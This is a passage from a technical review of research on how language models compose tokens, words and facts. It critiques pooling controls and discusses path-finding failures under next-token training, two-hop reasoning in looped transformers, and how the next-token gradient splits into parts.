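The size of the gap is less trustworthy. For GPT-2 models, word-level pooling shortens the definition prompts by about 3% on average. Merging one two-token word shortens a 15-token prompt by 7%, so if the prompts are about that long, at most about half of them contain anything to merge. Yet random grouping made GPT-2 large fail on 63% of the prompts at 25% of depth, and broadcasting made it fail on 90%. These controls therefore probably changed many prompts that word-level pooling left alone. A better control would merge as many tokens as word-level pooling does in each prompt, but merge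 neighbouring tokens from different words.

Broadcasting did between 46 and 91 points worse than ordinary pooling. Aljaafari and colleagues think this is because models rely on details spread over several positions. But broadcast and pooled vectors hold the same merged information, so both methods remove those details. At least some of the extra loss must come from the unfamiliar arrangement, which is the kind of damage the controls were meant to exclude.

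A small loss after pooling is good evidence that one vector can stand in for the word, but a large loss may mean only that the model handles merged vectors badly. Random grouping can't rule this out, since the average of two unrelated words may be less like the later layers' usual input than the average of two pieces of one word. Briefly training the later layers on merged vectors could help show whether the meaning is missing or the layers just can't use it yet. If accuracy recovered, the merged vectors already contained the meaning, and the later layers had only needed training to use it.

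### Model size and the missing comparison

Aljaafari and colleagues also report that larger models are more fragile, but their figures are mixed. The table shows the points lost with word-level mean pooling in two of their conditions.

| Model | Definitions, 25% of depth | Synonyms, 75% of depth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.7 | 94.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 4.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 4.2 | 66.3 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 4.5 | 22.2 |
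| Qwen-3B | 8.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama3-3B | 8.1 | 39.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.9 | 50.6 |

On definitions, losses grow with model size in the GPT-2 and Qwen families but shrink in Llama. On synonyms, losses grow with size in Llama, fall steeply in GPT-2, and fall and then rise in Qwen. Comparisons between families are even less reliable, because word-level pooling merges about three times the share of definition tokens in Llama and Gemma that it does in GPT-2 and Qwen.

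The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because all eight models learned by next-token prediction. Aljaafari and colleagues did not compare them with a model of the same design trained on another objective. Even if poor integration caused every loss in their tables, that poor integration could come from the training objective, the architecture, the tokeniser or the training text.

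### How models put words back together

More direct tests look for the merged vector that the model itself has made. This vector should sit at a word's last token, the only position in the word that can read all the others. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the vector at that position from a run of Llama2-7B and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The vector was the model's only information about the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out every token of the word in 64% of cases. For about 23% of the words, no layer's vector produced the correct word.

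Repeating a word tests whether the model knows which word it is, but a vector could pass by listing the word's pieces without holding its meaning. In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues made nonsense words by shuffling the pieces of real ones. A simple classifier could tell real words from nonsense words with 89% accuracy using the last token's vector at layer 13. It reached only 61% using the second-to-last token, where the word is still incomplete. The model therefore seems to recognise complete words and not just common sequences of pieces.

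They also added the merged vectors to the model's vocabulary, without changing any weights, and tested it on Wikipedia text. The model could read and write each new entry as a single token in place of several, and its predictions were as good as before or slightly better. Unlike pooling, this used vectors the model had made itself.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* shows how the early layers do this. The researchers split words that are normally a single token and compared the last piece's vector near the end of the network with the whole word's vector. The closer the two vectors were, the more often the model predicted the same next token for both. The predictions matched 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the closest vectors, and 24% in the fifth with the least close. For example, the model made the same predictions for "advanced" when it was split into "ad" and "vanced", but after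 "advance" and "d" it predicted "raft", as if the "d" had started the word "draft".

The attention step in Layer 1 brings information about the earlier piece to the last one. To find out what happens next, the researchers compared pairs such as "fo" + "lder", which the model assembles well, and "fo" + "od", which it assembles badly. Since the first piece is the same, attention brings nearly the same information in both cases, and copying its output from the good run to the bad one closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the feed-forward step's output closed 53%. The feed-forward step therefore combines the information from the first piece with the second.

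This mechanism mostly rebuilds split words. Copying the attention output closed 51% of the gap for split words, but 6% for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". The results therefore don't show that the mechanism also builds phrases.

The researchers found the same two steps in twelve models. Words came together within the first one to five layers in models that encode relative position by rotating vectors, and within five to ten layers in models that learn a separate vector for every position in the text. Size, tokeniser and training text did not explain the difference. All twelve models had next-token training, so the objective does not force words to come together only late in the network. The number of layers this takes seems to depend on how the architecture encodes position.

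*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that, in the early layers of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, the vectors at the last positions of multi-token words and names lose information about individual tokens. Only the information that a simple probe can read declines, since these vectors still almost always identify the whole text before them.

Other studies test which arithmetic operation resembles the way a model combines parts. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, took 3,432 words that can be either one token or two, such as "limit", which can be split into "li" and "mit". For each of six models, they added the vectors of the two pieces, applied the same rotation to every sum, and checked whether the nearest whole-word vector belonged to the right word. Adding worked better than multiplying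 or taking the difference. It worked at all depths in Aya and Gemma 2, and mostly in the earlier layers in Falcon and Qwen2.5. In Llama, it hardly worked beyond the starting vectors when the model processed the pieces separately, but it worked well in the middle layers when the model processed them together.

The pattern was almost the same before and after instruction training, so pretraining must have produced it. All six models learned to predict the next token, so the loss alone can't explain why they combine pieces differently. Peng and colleagues suspect the cause is the mix of training data. Part of the match may come from spelling, since the vectors retain information about word length.

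Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) found in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* that adding the vectors for a compound word's parts also predicts the model's vector for the whole word almost as well as any more complicated rule they tried. BERT, which learned by filling in hidden words, was much less compositional than the newer models from Mistral, OpenAI and Google. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the training objective, but the result doesn't support the idea that next-token prediction is worse for composition than filling in hidden words, the main alternative.

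### From words to phrases and sentences

Phrases are a harder test because their meaning depends on how the parts relate. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested whether twelve models could judge inferences with adjectives. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. They also trained probes to predict the right answer from the models' vectors at every fifth layer. The probes beat chance in every model and at every layer tested, while the models' own answers varied widely. On one test the score fell from 78 to 18 after instruction training. Dhar and colleagues conclude that models encode compositional structure but don't reliably use it.

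Both halves of this result need care, because some of the models probably leaned towards one answer whatever the phrase was, which makes their scores weak evidence about composition. On the test with the red car and the elephant, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33. The score is a weighted F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the two possible answers. On a test with equal numbers of each answer, a model that always says "yes" gets two thirds for "yes" and zero for "no", which averages to one third. On another test, three models with 2, 7 and 13 billion weights all scored exactly 78.49, which is the score for a constant answer that is right for about 85% of the items.

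A probe can also succeed without composition. If inferences involving "red" usually hold and inferences involving "small" usually don't, a probe that identifies only the adjective will beat chance. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show whether the models use the information they detect.

Stronger evidence comes from changing a representation and getting the predicted result. This requires a theory of how a vector can record who did what, since adding up word vectors gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same total. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, used a formula from 1990 that gives each word a vector and each role, such as subject or object, another. The formula multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector, then adds up the results for all the words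 in the sentence.

Suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for "cats", (1, 3) for "dogs", (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object, with the verb left out. Cats as subject gives (2, 0, 1, 0) and dogs as object gives (0, 1, 0, 3), for a total of (2, 1, 1, 3). With the roles swapped, the total is (1, 2, 3, 1). Adding only the two word vectors would give (3, 4) in both cases.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula, followed by a linear transformation, to the vectors of seven language models, including GPT-2 XL, Pythia-12b and Llama-3.1-8b. When they replaced a model's own vectors with the formula's output, its behaviour hardly changed. They could also move a word to another role in their representation of a sentence. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as though it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

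They then fitted the formula without any sentence that had "scientist" as its subject, and it still gave good vectors for sentences that did. Fodor and Pylyshyn worried that a network might have unconnected units for each pairing of a person with a role. If models stored "scientist as subject" as a separate item in this way, no formula fitted to other sentences could predict its vector. The models seem to use a shared way of attaching words to roles.

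"Scientist" was new as a subject to the formula, but it had surely appeared as a subject many times in the language models' pretraining data. The experiment therefore shows that the models' representations are systematic, but leaves open how they handle combinations absent from their own training. It is still strong evidence against the strong form of the objective claim, because GPT-2 XL and Pythia learned only by next-token prediction and their vectors fit a formula that binds parts to roles.

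### Homomorphism error

If a model composes, its vector for "jump twice" should be computable from its vector for "jump" by a rule that also works for "walk twice" and "look twice". Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves operations in this way a homomorphism. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, measure how far a model falls short of this. Write Φ(e) for the model's vector for an expression e at some layer, and ⋆ for a rule that combines vectors. The homomorphism error is the average of

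d(Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂)),

where e₁ ∘ e₂ is the combined expression and d is the mean squared difference between two vectors. Nobody knows in advance what rule a model uses, so An and Du train small networks to find the best one and average the error over three types of rule.

Researchers trained tiny transformers from scratch on commands similar to those in SCAN. The training commands had up to two basic actions in the main experiment, and the test commands had between 5 and 12. The researchers also inserted between 0 and 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", into the training prompts. As the noise increased, the error for words like "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and test accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%. In a curve fitted to the results, the error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy between noise levels (R² = 0.73).

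This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the variation was only about five percentage points. The noise may have raised the error and lowered the accuracy separately, so the two could move together without one causing the other. The curve was also quadratic or cubic, and such curves fit a small set of points more easily than a straight line does. The test commands were also longer than the training commands, and in SCAN much of the failure on long commands came from stopping at the wrong point.

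To test for a causal link, An and Du added the error to the next-token loss as a penalty and trained a second set of models. The error fell clearly, and accuracy on the long commands improved by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.023, five random seeds).

The penalty may not have worked for the reason they give, because of how they define the vector for a combined expression. For "jump twice", the target is the average of the vectors at "jump" and "twice". The rule in the penalty takes both vectors as input, so it can reach zero error by averaging them, whatever they contain. A model that had learned nothing about "twice" could therefore score perfectly. The measure would be a much better test of composition if the target were a vector the model computed for the whole expression, such as the one at its last token, where Kaplan and colleagues found representations of whole words.

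## Checking whether earlier tokens give the answer away

An and Du's models did better on long commands when trained with a penalty added to the next-token loss. On some tasks, models trained with the plain loss do much worse, learning every part of the answer except the one that takes several steps to work out. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a path-finding task where this happens and attributed the failure to a feature of training called teacher forcing.

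Under teacher forcing, a model predicts each token of a training text after reading the correct tokens before it, even where it would have written something else. When it later generates text, it reads its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Critics of next-token prediction often point to this difference. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. But these critics assume that training has already produced a model that is right 99% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan asked whether teacher forcing can stop a model from becoming that accurate.

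### A path with one hard step

Their task uses graphs in which several arms lead outward from a start node. The model has to write the path from the start to a goal at the end of one arm. Here is a small graph with two arms:

```
50 → 17 → 83 → 4 → 62
50 → 31 → 9 → 75 → 28
```

The model never sees this drawing. It reads the edges as pairs of numbers in random order, followed by the start, the goal and the path:

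```
9 75 | 50 17 | 83 4 | 31 9 | 4 62 | 50 31 | 75 28 | 17 83 / 50 28 = 50 31 9 75 28
```

Training scores only the five numbers after the equals sign. The table shows how a model could predict each of them.

| Token to predict | Path so far | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | (nothing) | Copy the start from the question |
| 31 | 50 | Trace back from 28, since 50 leads to both 17 and 31 |
| 9 | 50 31 | Copy from the edge "31 9" |
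| 75 | 50 31 9 | Copy from the edge "9 75" |
| 28 | 50 31 9 75 | Copy from the edge "75 28", or from the question |

Only the choice between 17 and 31 is hard. Before it writes 31, the model has to find that 75 leads to 28, that 9 leads to 75 and that 31 leads to 9. If it guesses instead, it will be right half the time.

The lowest possible next-token loss requires the right choice here, so any failure supports the training claim, not the objective claim.

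Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a network learns early to copy from an edge because copying is simple. The loss on 9, 75 and 28 then falls to almost zero, so those tokens no longer train the network to trace back. The only remaining signal comes from the choice of arm, and a network that gets two of the three lookups right usually ends up at an unrelated node, which helps no more than a guess. If there were ten candidate operations for each lookup, only one of the 1,000 possible sequences would lower the loss. The argument is informal, and Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that a network might find the solution faster because all the lookups are the same operation.

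### What the models learned

They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape, with node numbers drawn at random from 0 to 99, and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. GPT-Mini (a small transformer) and Mamba started from scratch, while GPT-2 large had already been trained on ordinary text. The table gives the percentage of complete paths that each model got right.

| Graph | Chance | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 large | Mamba |
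|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| 2 arms, paths of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| 5 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| 10 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |

The models fitted their training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs they did no better than picking an arm at random. Mamba, which has no attention, failed too, so the failure isn't specific to transformers.

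To check that the models were copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen first node and let them continue. On these graphs, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

They also trained GPT-2 large to predict only the hard token, with the rest of the path removed. It still scored 50.2% with two arms and 18.9% with five. So the hard token was difficult to learn even on its own, and training on the easy tokens neither caused that difficulty nor helped the model overcome it.

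### Dummy tokens and reversed paths

Bachmann and Nagarajan fixed this by replacing every earlier path token in the input with the same dummy token, while still training the model to predict the real path. At test time the model also read dummy tokens in place of its own output. The model then has no earlier path tokens to copy from, so predicting the later tokens becomes an easier version of predicting the hard one. In the small graph, finding 75 takes one lookup back from the goal, finding 9 takes two and finding 31 takes three.

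With this training, GPT-2 large scored between 97.8% and 99.9% on five-node paths with two, five or ten arms, and 98.8% on ten-node paths with two arms. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as the explanation predicts. But it scored zero with 20-node paths or 20 arms. GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graphs, and Mamba solved none. In most of these failures the models could not fit even the training graphs, so removing the shortcut often left a task that was too hard to learn.

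Another change kept teacher forcing and the next-token loss but reversed the path, so the model wrote 28, 75, 9, 31, 50. Every token then follows from the one before by a single lookup. All three models scored at least 96% with up to ten arms. This shows that the lookups are easy to learn, but it doesn't show that a network can learn to do several internally before it writes anything.

### The dispute over the cause

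Frydenlund (2025) argues in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that the failure is weak evidence about next-token prediction in general. Frydenlund agrees that models learn to copy, and confirms that small transformers fail under the standard training even on graphs of nine nodes, the size of the example above. The models saw 100 million freshly generated graphs, so a shortage of data was not the whole problem.

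On Frydenlund's account, the trouble is that the training examples give too much help. Showing the model the correct earlier nodes turns what could have been practice at tracing back into practice at copying. The model then never sees simpler versions of the hard step. Frydenlund calls this "supervision adulteration" and tested the idea by supplying the simpler versions in several ways:

- **Hiding some of the path.** Training covered or replaced some of the earlier path tokens at random, instead of all of them. When 31 is hidden, for example, the model can only find 9 by going back two steps from 28.
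- **Naming a nearer goal.** The question sometimes gave a node partway along the arm as the goal. With 9 as the goal, the model needs only one lookup to find 31.
- **Mixing path lengths.** Short paths gave practice at short traces. Varying the number of arms did not seem to help.
- **Training on branching arms.** When the arms branched in a particular way, the model sometimes had to choose again further along. It then learned to solve the plain graphs, which it could not do after training on plain graphs alone.

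All these methods used teacher forcing and made the task learnable, at least on small graphs. The last three still let the model copy many tokens, so a model can learn to trace back even when much of the answer can be copied. Another method, which trained the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the path in order, worked on larger graphs than most of the others, but Frydenlund acknowledges that it goes beyond next-token prediction.

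Copying did not explain all of the difficulty. The task became learnable when the list gave each arm's edges in order from the start, even if edges from other arms were mixed in. A transformer can pass information only forwards through the text, so when the edges are shuffled, it must use one rule for an edge listed before the next edge it needs and another for an edge listed after it. The number of distinct graphs also mattered. With a fixed set of training graphs and settings close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's, naming a nearer goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* also attributes differences between published scores on the task to whether researchers generate fresh graphs for every training batch.

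In one of Frydenlund's failed experiments, the model first had to write each arm's opening node and end node as a pair. After writing an opening node, it only had to follow that arm to its end, without choosing between arms. It learned the task in just 4 of 80 runs, which suggests that the hard part is following a chain of edges internally rather than choosing between arms.

None of the methods kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous, and the models were tiny, with 64 numbers in each vector. Frydenlund also leaves open why the simpler versions are necessary. The experiments refute the idea that next-token training can never teach this computation, but they do not show that models would learn it efficiently from text that lacks the simpler versions.

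In an online *FAQ* about the original study, Nagarajan concedes much of this. The complete failure depends on arms that do not branch, which is unlike language, and Nagarajan expects a mixture of path lengths to solve it. The remaining concern is that even if a model eventually recovers from copying, it could need more data and computation than it would with a better objective. For ordinary text, slower learning is more plausible than complete failure.

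### A 2026 test without the shortcut

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared next-token training with training models to predict several future tokens from each position. On graphs with two arms and five-node paths, next-token models stayed at 50% however many graphs they were trained on. Models trained to predict two tokens ahead reached 100% with 500,000 training graphs.

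They then gave every node on the path more than one branch, so the previous node no longer determined the next one. Next-token models improved with more data and more weights, which supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's account of the shortcut, but still did worse than the multi-token models in most settings. Copying therefore can't explain the whole difference.

To find the rest of the explanation, Huang and colleagues studied a simplified two-layer transformer on paths of three nodes. Suppose the arms are 50 → 17 → 62 and 50 → 31 → 28, and the input ends with the goal and then the start, "28 50". The model has to predict 31. It can do so if its first layer attends to the second-to-last position, which holds the goal, and its second layer finds the edge that ends in 28.

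At the start of training, the second layer has learned nothing and attends evenly to the whole input. The loss on 31 therefore pushes the first layer to attend wherever 31 might appear, which is never the second-to-last position, because the goal is always there. So next-token training steers the first layer away from the position it needs. Training to predict two tokens ahead adds an output that reads the first layer directly and has 28 as its target. This pushes the first layer towards that position, and the second layer can then learn its part.

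Their proof shows that a network can contain a solution that next-token training cannot find, which is consistent with the training claim. But the proof assumes that several of the network's weights are fixed in advance, and Bachmann and Nagarajan had expected paths this short to be easy for an ordinary model. An eight-layer transformer trained on larger graphs showed similar attention patterns under multi-token training, which is some evidence that the mechanism is not limited to the simplified case.

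### Paths stored in the weights

In all these experiments, each question came with its own graph. Results on the same kind of task can be very different when a model has to use facts it learned in training, as it does to answer "Where was a's mother born?" Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models on one large, fixed graph of the same star shape. The models were trained on every edge as a separate two-token example, in both directions, and on writing the path from the start to the end node for 75% of the arms. The test used the other arms, so the models had learned every edge on a test path but had never been trained on those edges combined.

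Next-token models succeeded on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with paths of 6 to 10 steps. Some runs reached 100% accuracy on the unseen arms, where guessing would succeed at most once in 5,000 tries. This held for both transformers and Mamba.

One possible explanation was that copying is harder when the edges are in the weights, so training on the later tokens still teaches the model to trace back. In that case the model should learn the nodes nearest the goal first, as GPT-2 large did with dummy tokens, but these models learned the nodes in no particular order. When the researchers removed every later token from the loss and trained only on the hard token, the models still learned to predict it, sometimes perfectly. GPT-2 large had stayed at chance in the same test when the graph was in the input.

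The researchers traced this success to the vectors the models learned for the nodes. Nodes on the same arm ended up with similar vectors, although most pairs of them never appeared together in training. If the vectors for 31 and 28 are close and the vector for 17 is far away, a model can choose 31 by comparing vectors once instead of doing three lookups. When the researchers froze the vectors at random values, the models failed.

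The similar vectors appeared even when the model trained only on single edges, so a next-token loss on pairs of neighbouring nodes had produced a map of the whole graph. This is evidence against the view that the loss rewards only local co-occurrence. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't yet explain why the network learns this map when it could store the edges in a plain lookup table, which gradient descent finds sooner. For the largest graphs, training on edges in both directions was essential. The researchers caution that they used an artificial task and fairly small models, and that results on multi-step questions in natural language have been mixed.

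Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found that memorising a graph does not always produce such a map. Their transformers learned the edges of 60-node graphs almost perfectly. On simple chains and cycles, the distances between the models' vectors had a correlation of only 0.04 with distances in the graph. On graphs that mixed local links with a few random long-range ones, the correlation was 0.63. They attribute the difference to how interchangeable the nodes are. They did not test path-finding. Noroozizadeh and colleagues, who did find organised vectors on small cycles, note that some useful arrangements place neighbouring nodes far apart. A simple comparison of distances would miss those arrangements.

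*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) extends the idea to facts about people. It gives a theoretical account of how a network could use organised vectors to answer questions such as who the mother of someone's wife is. It also proves that writing out the intermediate steps avoids a limit on how much the network can store.

### How to check another task

The same check works on any training text with a multi-step answer. It tests whether the question and the earlier answer tokens determine each answer token by a simple rule, such as copying from an edge. Tokens that no such rule determines are the hard part of the task, so the model's accuracy on them should be measured separately and compared with guessing.

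Average accuracy can hide a complete failure. A model that copies four tokens of a five-token path and guesses between two arms for the fifth has an average token accuracy of 90%. With a 20-token path, the average rises to 97.5%, but the model still picks the wrong arm half the time. The mean loss is also low, at 0.14 nats per token for the short path and 0.03 for the long one.

Replacing an earlier answer token with a wrong one, as Bachmann and Nagarajan did, shows whether the model is copying. If its later tokens follow from the wrong one, its accuracy on later tokens is not evidence that it worked out the answer. Training on the hard token alone then helps to separate two causes of failure. If the model learns that token alone but not as part of the full answer, the other tokens are interfering. If it fails both times, it probably needs simpler examples of the same step, or to write the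 answer in a different order.

The order matters for two-hop questions too. A model could predict every token correctly in "a's mother is b, and b was born in c" and still be unable to predict c in "a's mother's birthplace is c", which leaves out the mother's name.

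## Comparing next-token training with answer-only training

Zhang and Chen trained networks on two-hop sentences such as "a's mother's birthplace is c" with either the next-token loss or the answer-only loss, which scores only c, and kept everything else the same. This appears to be the most direct published test of whether the next-token loss harms this kind of composition.

### A world with two graphs

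The invented world has 50 relations and 1,000 entities, split into two separate graphs of 500 entities each. The relations are abstract symbols, but "mother" and "birthplace" can stand in for them here. Every entity has ten facts, each linking it by a different relation to another entity in its own graph. Each graph therefore has 5,000 single facts. Each fact leads to an entity with ten facts of its own, which makes 50,000 two-hop chains per graph.

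Zhang and Chen wrote each fact as a short sentence, such as "a's mother is b." or "a's mother's birthplace is c.", with one token for each entity and relation. The training set contained all 10,000 single facts from both graphs, plus 10,000 two-hop sentences about the first graph only.

They tested each network on 2,000 other two-hop questions about the first graph and 2,000 about the second. The first-graph questions are easier because the average first-graph entity was the bridge in 20 training sentences, so a network could pass with a second hop that works only for those entities. No second-graph entity appeared in any two-hop sentence, so the second-graph questions require a method learned on other entities. Guessing would succeed about 1% of the time, because each relation has about 100 facts in each graph.

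The next-token loss scores seven tokens in a two-hop sentence, but the earlier text determines only four of them. It does not determine the relation after "a's", the choice between "is" and another "'s" after "a's mother", or the relation after "a's mother's". The answer-only loss does not score these three tokens.

### Why a plain transformer needs two copies of a fact

Three networks scored 1.2% or less on second-graph questions under both losses: an ordinary eight-layer transformer, a looped transformer that runs the same four layers twice, and a looped design called DiscoLoop. In this test, the choice of loss mattered only with the right architecture.

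Wang, Yue and colleagues had already explained the failure of the ordinary transformer in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 single facts, scoring only the answers. They also built two-hop training sentences from 95% of the facts, about seven per fact. The model fitted its training sentences after about 14,000 steps, but up to then it had answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions built from the same facts. With roughly 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them, a late improvement known as grokking. On questions built from the other 5% of facts, which never appeared in a two-hop training sentence, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

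Wang and colleagues looked inside the network and found that the lower layers recalled the bridge and the upper layers looked up the second fact. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers can't use a fact stored only in the lower ones. To use "b was born in c" as a second hop, a model needs another copy of that fact in its upper layers. Training creates that copy only when the fact is the second hop in some training sentence.

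The same account explains the grokking. Memorising every answer in this training set requires storing 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-hop facts, while composing the two-hop answers requires at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 items. The model memorises first, but training also penalises large weights, which slowly favours the solution that stores less. More two-hop sentences per fact increase the storage that memorising requires, and the model learned to compose sooner when this ratio was higher. Adding entities at the same ratio made no difference.

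Training data can produce the second copies, but only for the facts it covers. Wang and colleagues computed the training loss only on the answers, so the next-token loss cannot have caused the failure on the other facts.

### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer needs only one copy of each fact, because the layers that recall the bridge on the first pass can look up its birthplace on the second. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, using the same numbers of facts and two-hop sentences as Wang and colleagues and again scoring only the answer. A four-layer network run once never learned to combine facts it had seen only individually, and neither did an eight-layer network, which does as much computation as two passes through four layers. Networks that ran the four layers two or more times did learn to, after about 7,000 passes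 over the data with two loops and 2,000 with four. They first memorised the training sentences, then learned to answer new questions about facts they had seen in other two-hop sentences, and much later learned to combine facts that had never appeared in one.

Zhang and Chen's looped transformer was trained on only two sentences per first-graph fact. Using four let it answer every first-graph question under the answer-only loss, but its second-graph accuracy never rose above 7.2%.

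In *DiscoLoop*, which introduced the two-graph world, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found another obstacle. Their looped transformer correctly answered 71.1% of first-graph questions and 8.3% of second-graph ones. After the first pass, the vector at the first relation already predicted the right bridge with a probability of almost 1. But it pointed in a rather different direction from the starting vector of the bridge's token, which is what the layers receive for an entity in a single-fact sentence. The cosine similarity was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction. When the researchers mixed the two vectors in roughly equal parts between passes, accuracy on both graphs rose to nearly 100% without further training.

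DiscoLoop builds this correction into the network. After the first pass, it converts the prediction at each position back into a starting vector and adds it to the vector at that position. Fu and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on both graphs.

Zhang and Chen could not reproduce that result in 32 runs with various settings. Their DiscoLoop networks learned to produce memorised answers on the first pass and copy them on the second. When they put a wrong entity into the correction at the answer position, the final answer to every test question became that entity. When they removed the correction only at that position, two runs reached 97% and 100% on the second graph. Zhang and Chen don't know which unreported setting allowed the original networks to avoid copying.

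### How Baton passes on the bridge

Zhang and Chen then designed a family of looped transformers called Baton. The version they studied most, Baton-Q₀, answers "a's mother's birthplace is" in these steps:

1. On the first pass, the network keeps an extra vector at every position. The one at the second "'s" can read only "a's mother", and it starts out almost identical to the vector for "is". The layers therefore process something very close to "a's mother is", which they have learned to complete with b.
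2. Between the passes, the network turns that prediction into a weighted average of token starting vectors. If the prediction is confident, the result is nearly the starting vector of b. The network writes it into a slot.
3. On the second pass, the vector at the final "is" reads the slot and the word "birthplace". The same layers now process something close to "b's birthplace is", which is another fact they know.

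At the final "is", the model can read only the slots at earlier positions, so it can't copy an answer from the first pass. The loss also excludes the extra vectors, so no training target pushes the first hop to predict anything other than the bridge.

Zhang and Chen tested the second step by passing on the raw vector instead of the converted one. Accuracy on the second graph then stayed at or below 3%, although the extra vector still predicted the right bridge for at least 99.9% of questions. As in Fu and colleagues' experiment, the second pass needed the bridge as a token.

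A simpler version, Baton-H, has no extra vectors and takes the bridge from the ordinary vector at the second "'s". Under the next-token loss, the target for that vector is the next word, "birthplace", so the vector is trained to predict a relation when the second pass needs a person. Baton-H ended at about 99% on the second graph with the answer-only loss and at 0% with the next-token loss. Removing that target from the next-token loss let all four runs reach between 81% and 98%, though they later fell to 6% on average. This is the study's clearest case of the next-token loss blocking composition, and it depends on the same vector being used both to predict the next word and to supply the bridge.

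### What the loss did to Baton-Q₀

With the answer-only loss, all six runs of Baton-Q₀ ended with 96% to 100% accuracy on second-graph questions, averaging 99%. With the next-token loss, the same network reached an average peak of 78% on these questions, then fell to an average of 49%, with final results ranging from 14% to 86%. It still answered all the first-graph questions correctly, so accuracy fell only on the combinations that training never covered.

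The next-token loss also slowed the ordinary transformer, but only on the easier test. With 20,000 two-hop sentences in training, the eight-layer network ended at 74% on first-graph questions under the answer-only loss and 30% under the next-token loss. The simple looped network ended at 100% and 15%, respectively.

More examples of composition didn't help Baton-Q₀. In four runs with twice as many two-hop sentences, its final score under the next-token loss fell from 52% to 29%. Stopping training early worked better. Zhang and Chen used half of the second-graph questions to choose the best saved copy of each network and tested it on the other half. The chosen copies averaged 81%, though two of the six scored only 53% and 55%. A developer would need suitable questions to choose a copy this way. The training loss doesn't show the decline because it isn't computed on second-graph questions.

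These results support the training claim, because the network found a composing solution and then lost it.

### Splitting the gradient into three parts

To find out which part of the next-token loss causes the decline, Zhang and Chen split its gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the model's output. For each token v in the vocabulary, the network produces a score s(v), which it turns into a probability

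q(v) = exp s(v) / Σ exp s(u).

If the text goes on with token y, the loss is

−ln q(y) = −s(y) + ln Σ exp s(u).

The derivative of this loss with respect to s(v) is q(v) − t(v), where t(v) is 1 for the token that comes next and 0 for every other token. Training lowers the score s(v) when the derivative is positive and raises it when the derivative is negative.

Zhang and Chen then brought in two other sets of probabilities. The first, p_train, is how often each token follows a given context in the training set. The second, p_ref, is the best prediction that uses only the facts of the world and treats all entities alike. After "a's mother's", for example, p_ref gives 10% to each of the ten relations that b has. Adding and subtracting both gives

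q − t = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − t).

Suppose the training set contains "a's mother's birthplace" and "a's mother's employer" once each, and no other continuation of "a's mother's". The network gives each of b's ten relations a probability of 10%, and the current training sentence has "birthplace". The gradient then splits as follows.

| Next token | Whole gradient | q − p_ref | p_ref − p_train | p_train − t |
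|---|---|---|---|---|
| birthplace | −0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| employer | 0.1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| each of the other eight | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The q − p_ref column is zero because the network already makes the reference prediction. The p_ref − p_train column pushes the network to memorise which two relations happened to follow this phrase. The p_train − t column depends on the current training sentence and reverses for the "employer" sentence. It averages to zero over the whole training set, so it is a kind of noise.

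The loss itself splits in a similar way, extending the division into entropy and divergence. Averaged over the training tokens,

loss = entropy of the training set + R + the average of ln(p_ref / q),

where R is the average of ln(p_train / p_ref). Only the last term depends on the network. It is zero if the network predicts p_ref and −R if it copies the training frequencies exactly. R is therefore the reward for memorising those frequencies instead of stopping at what the facts justify.

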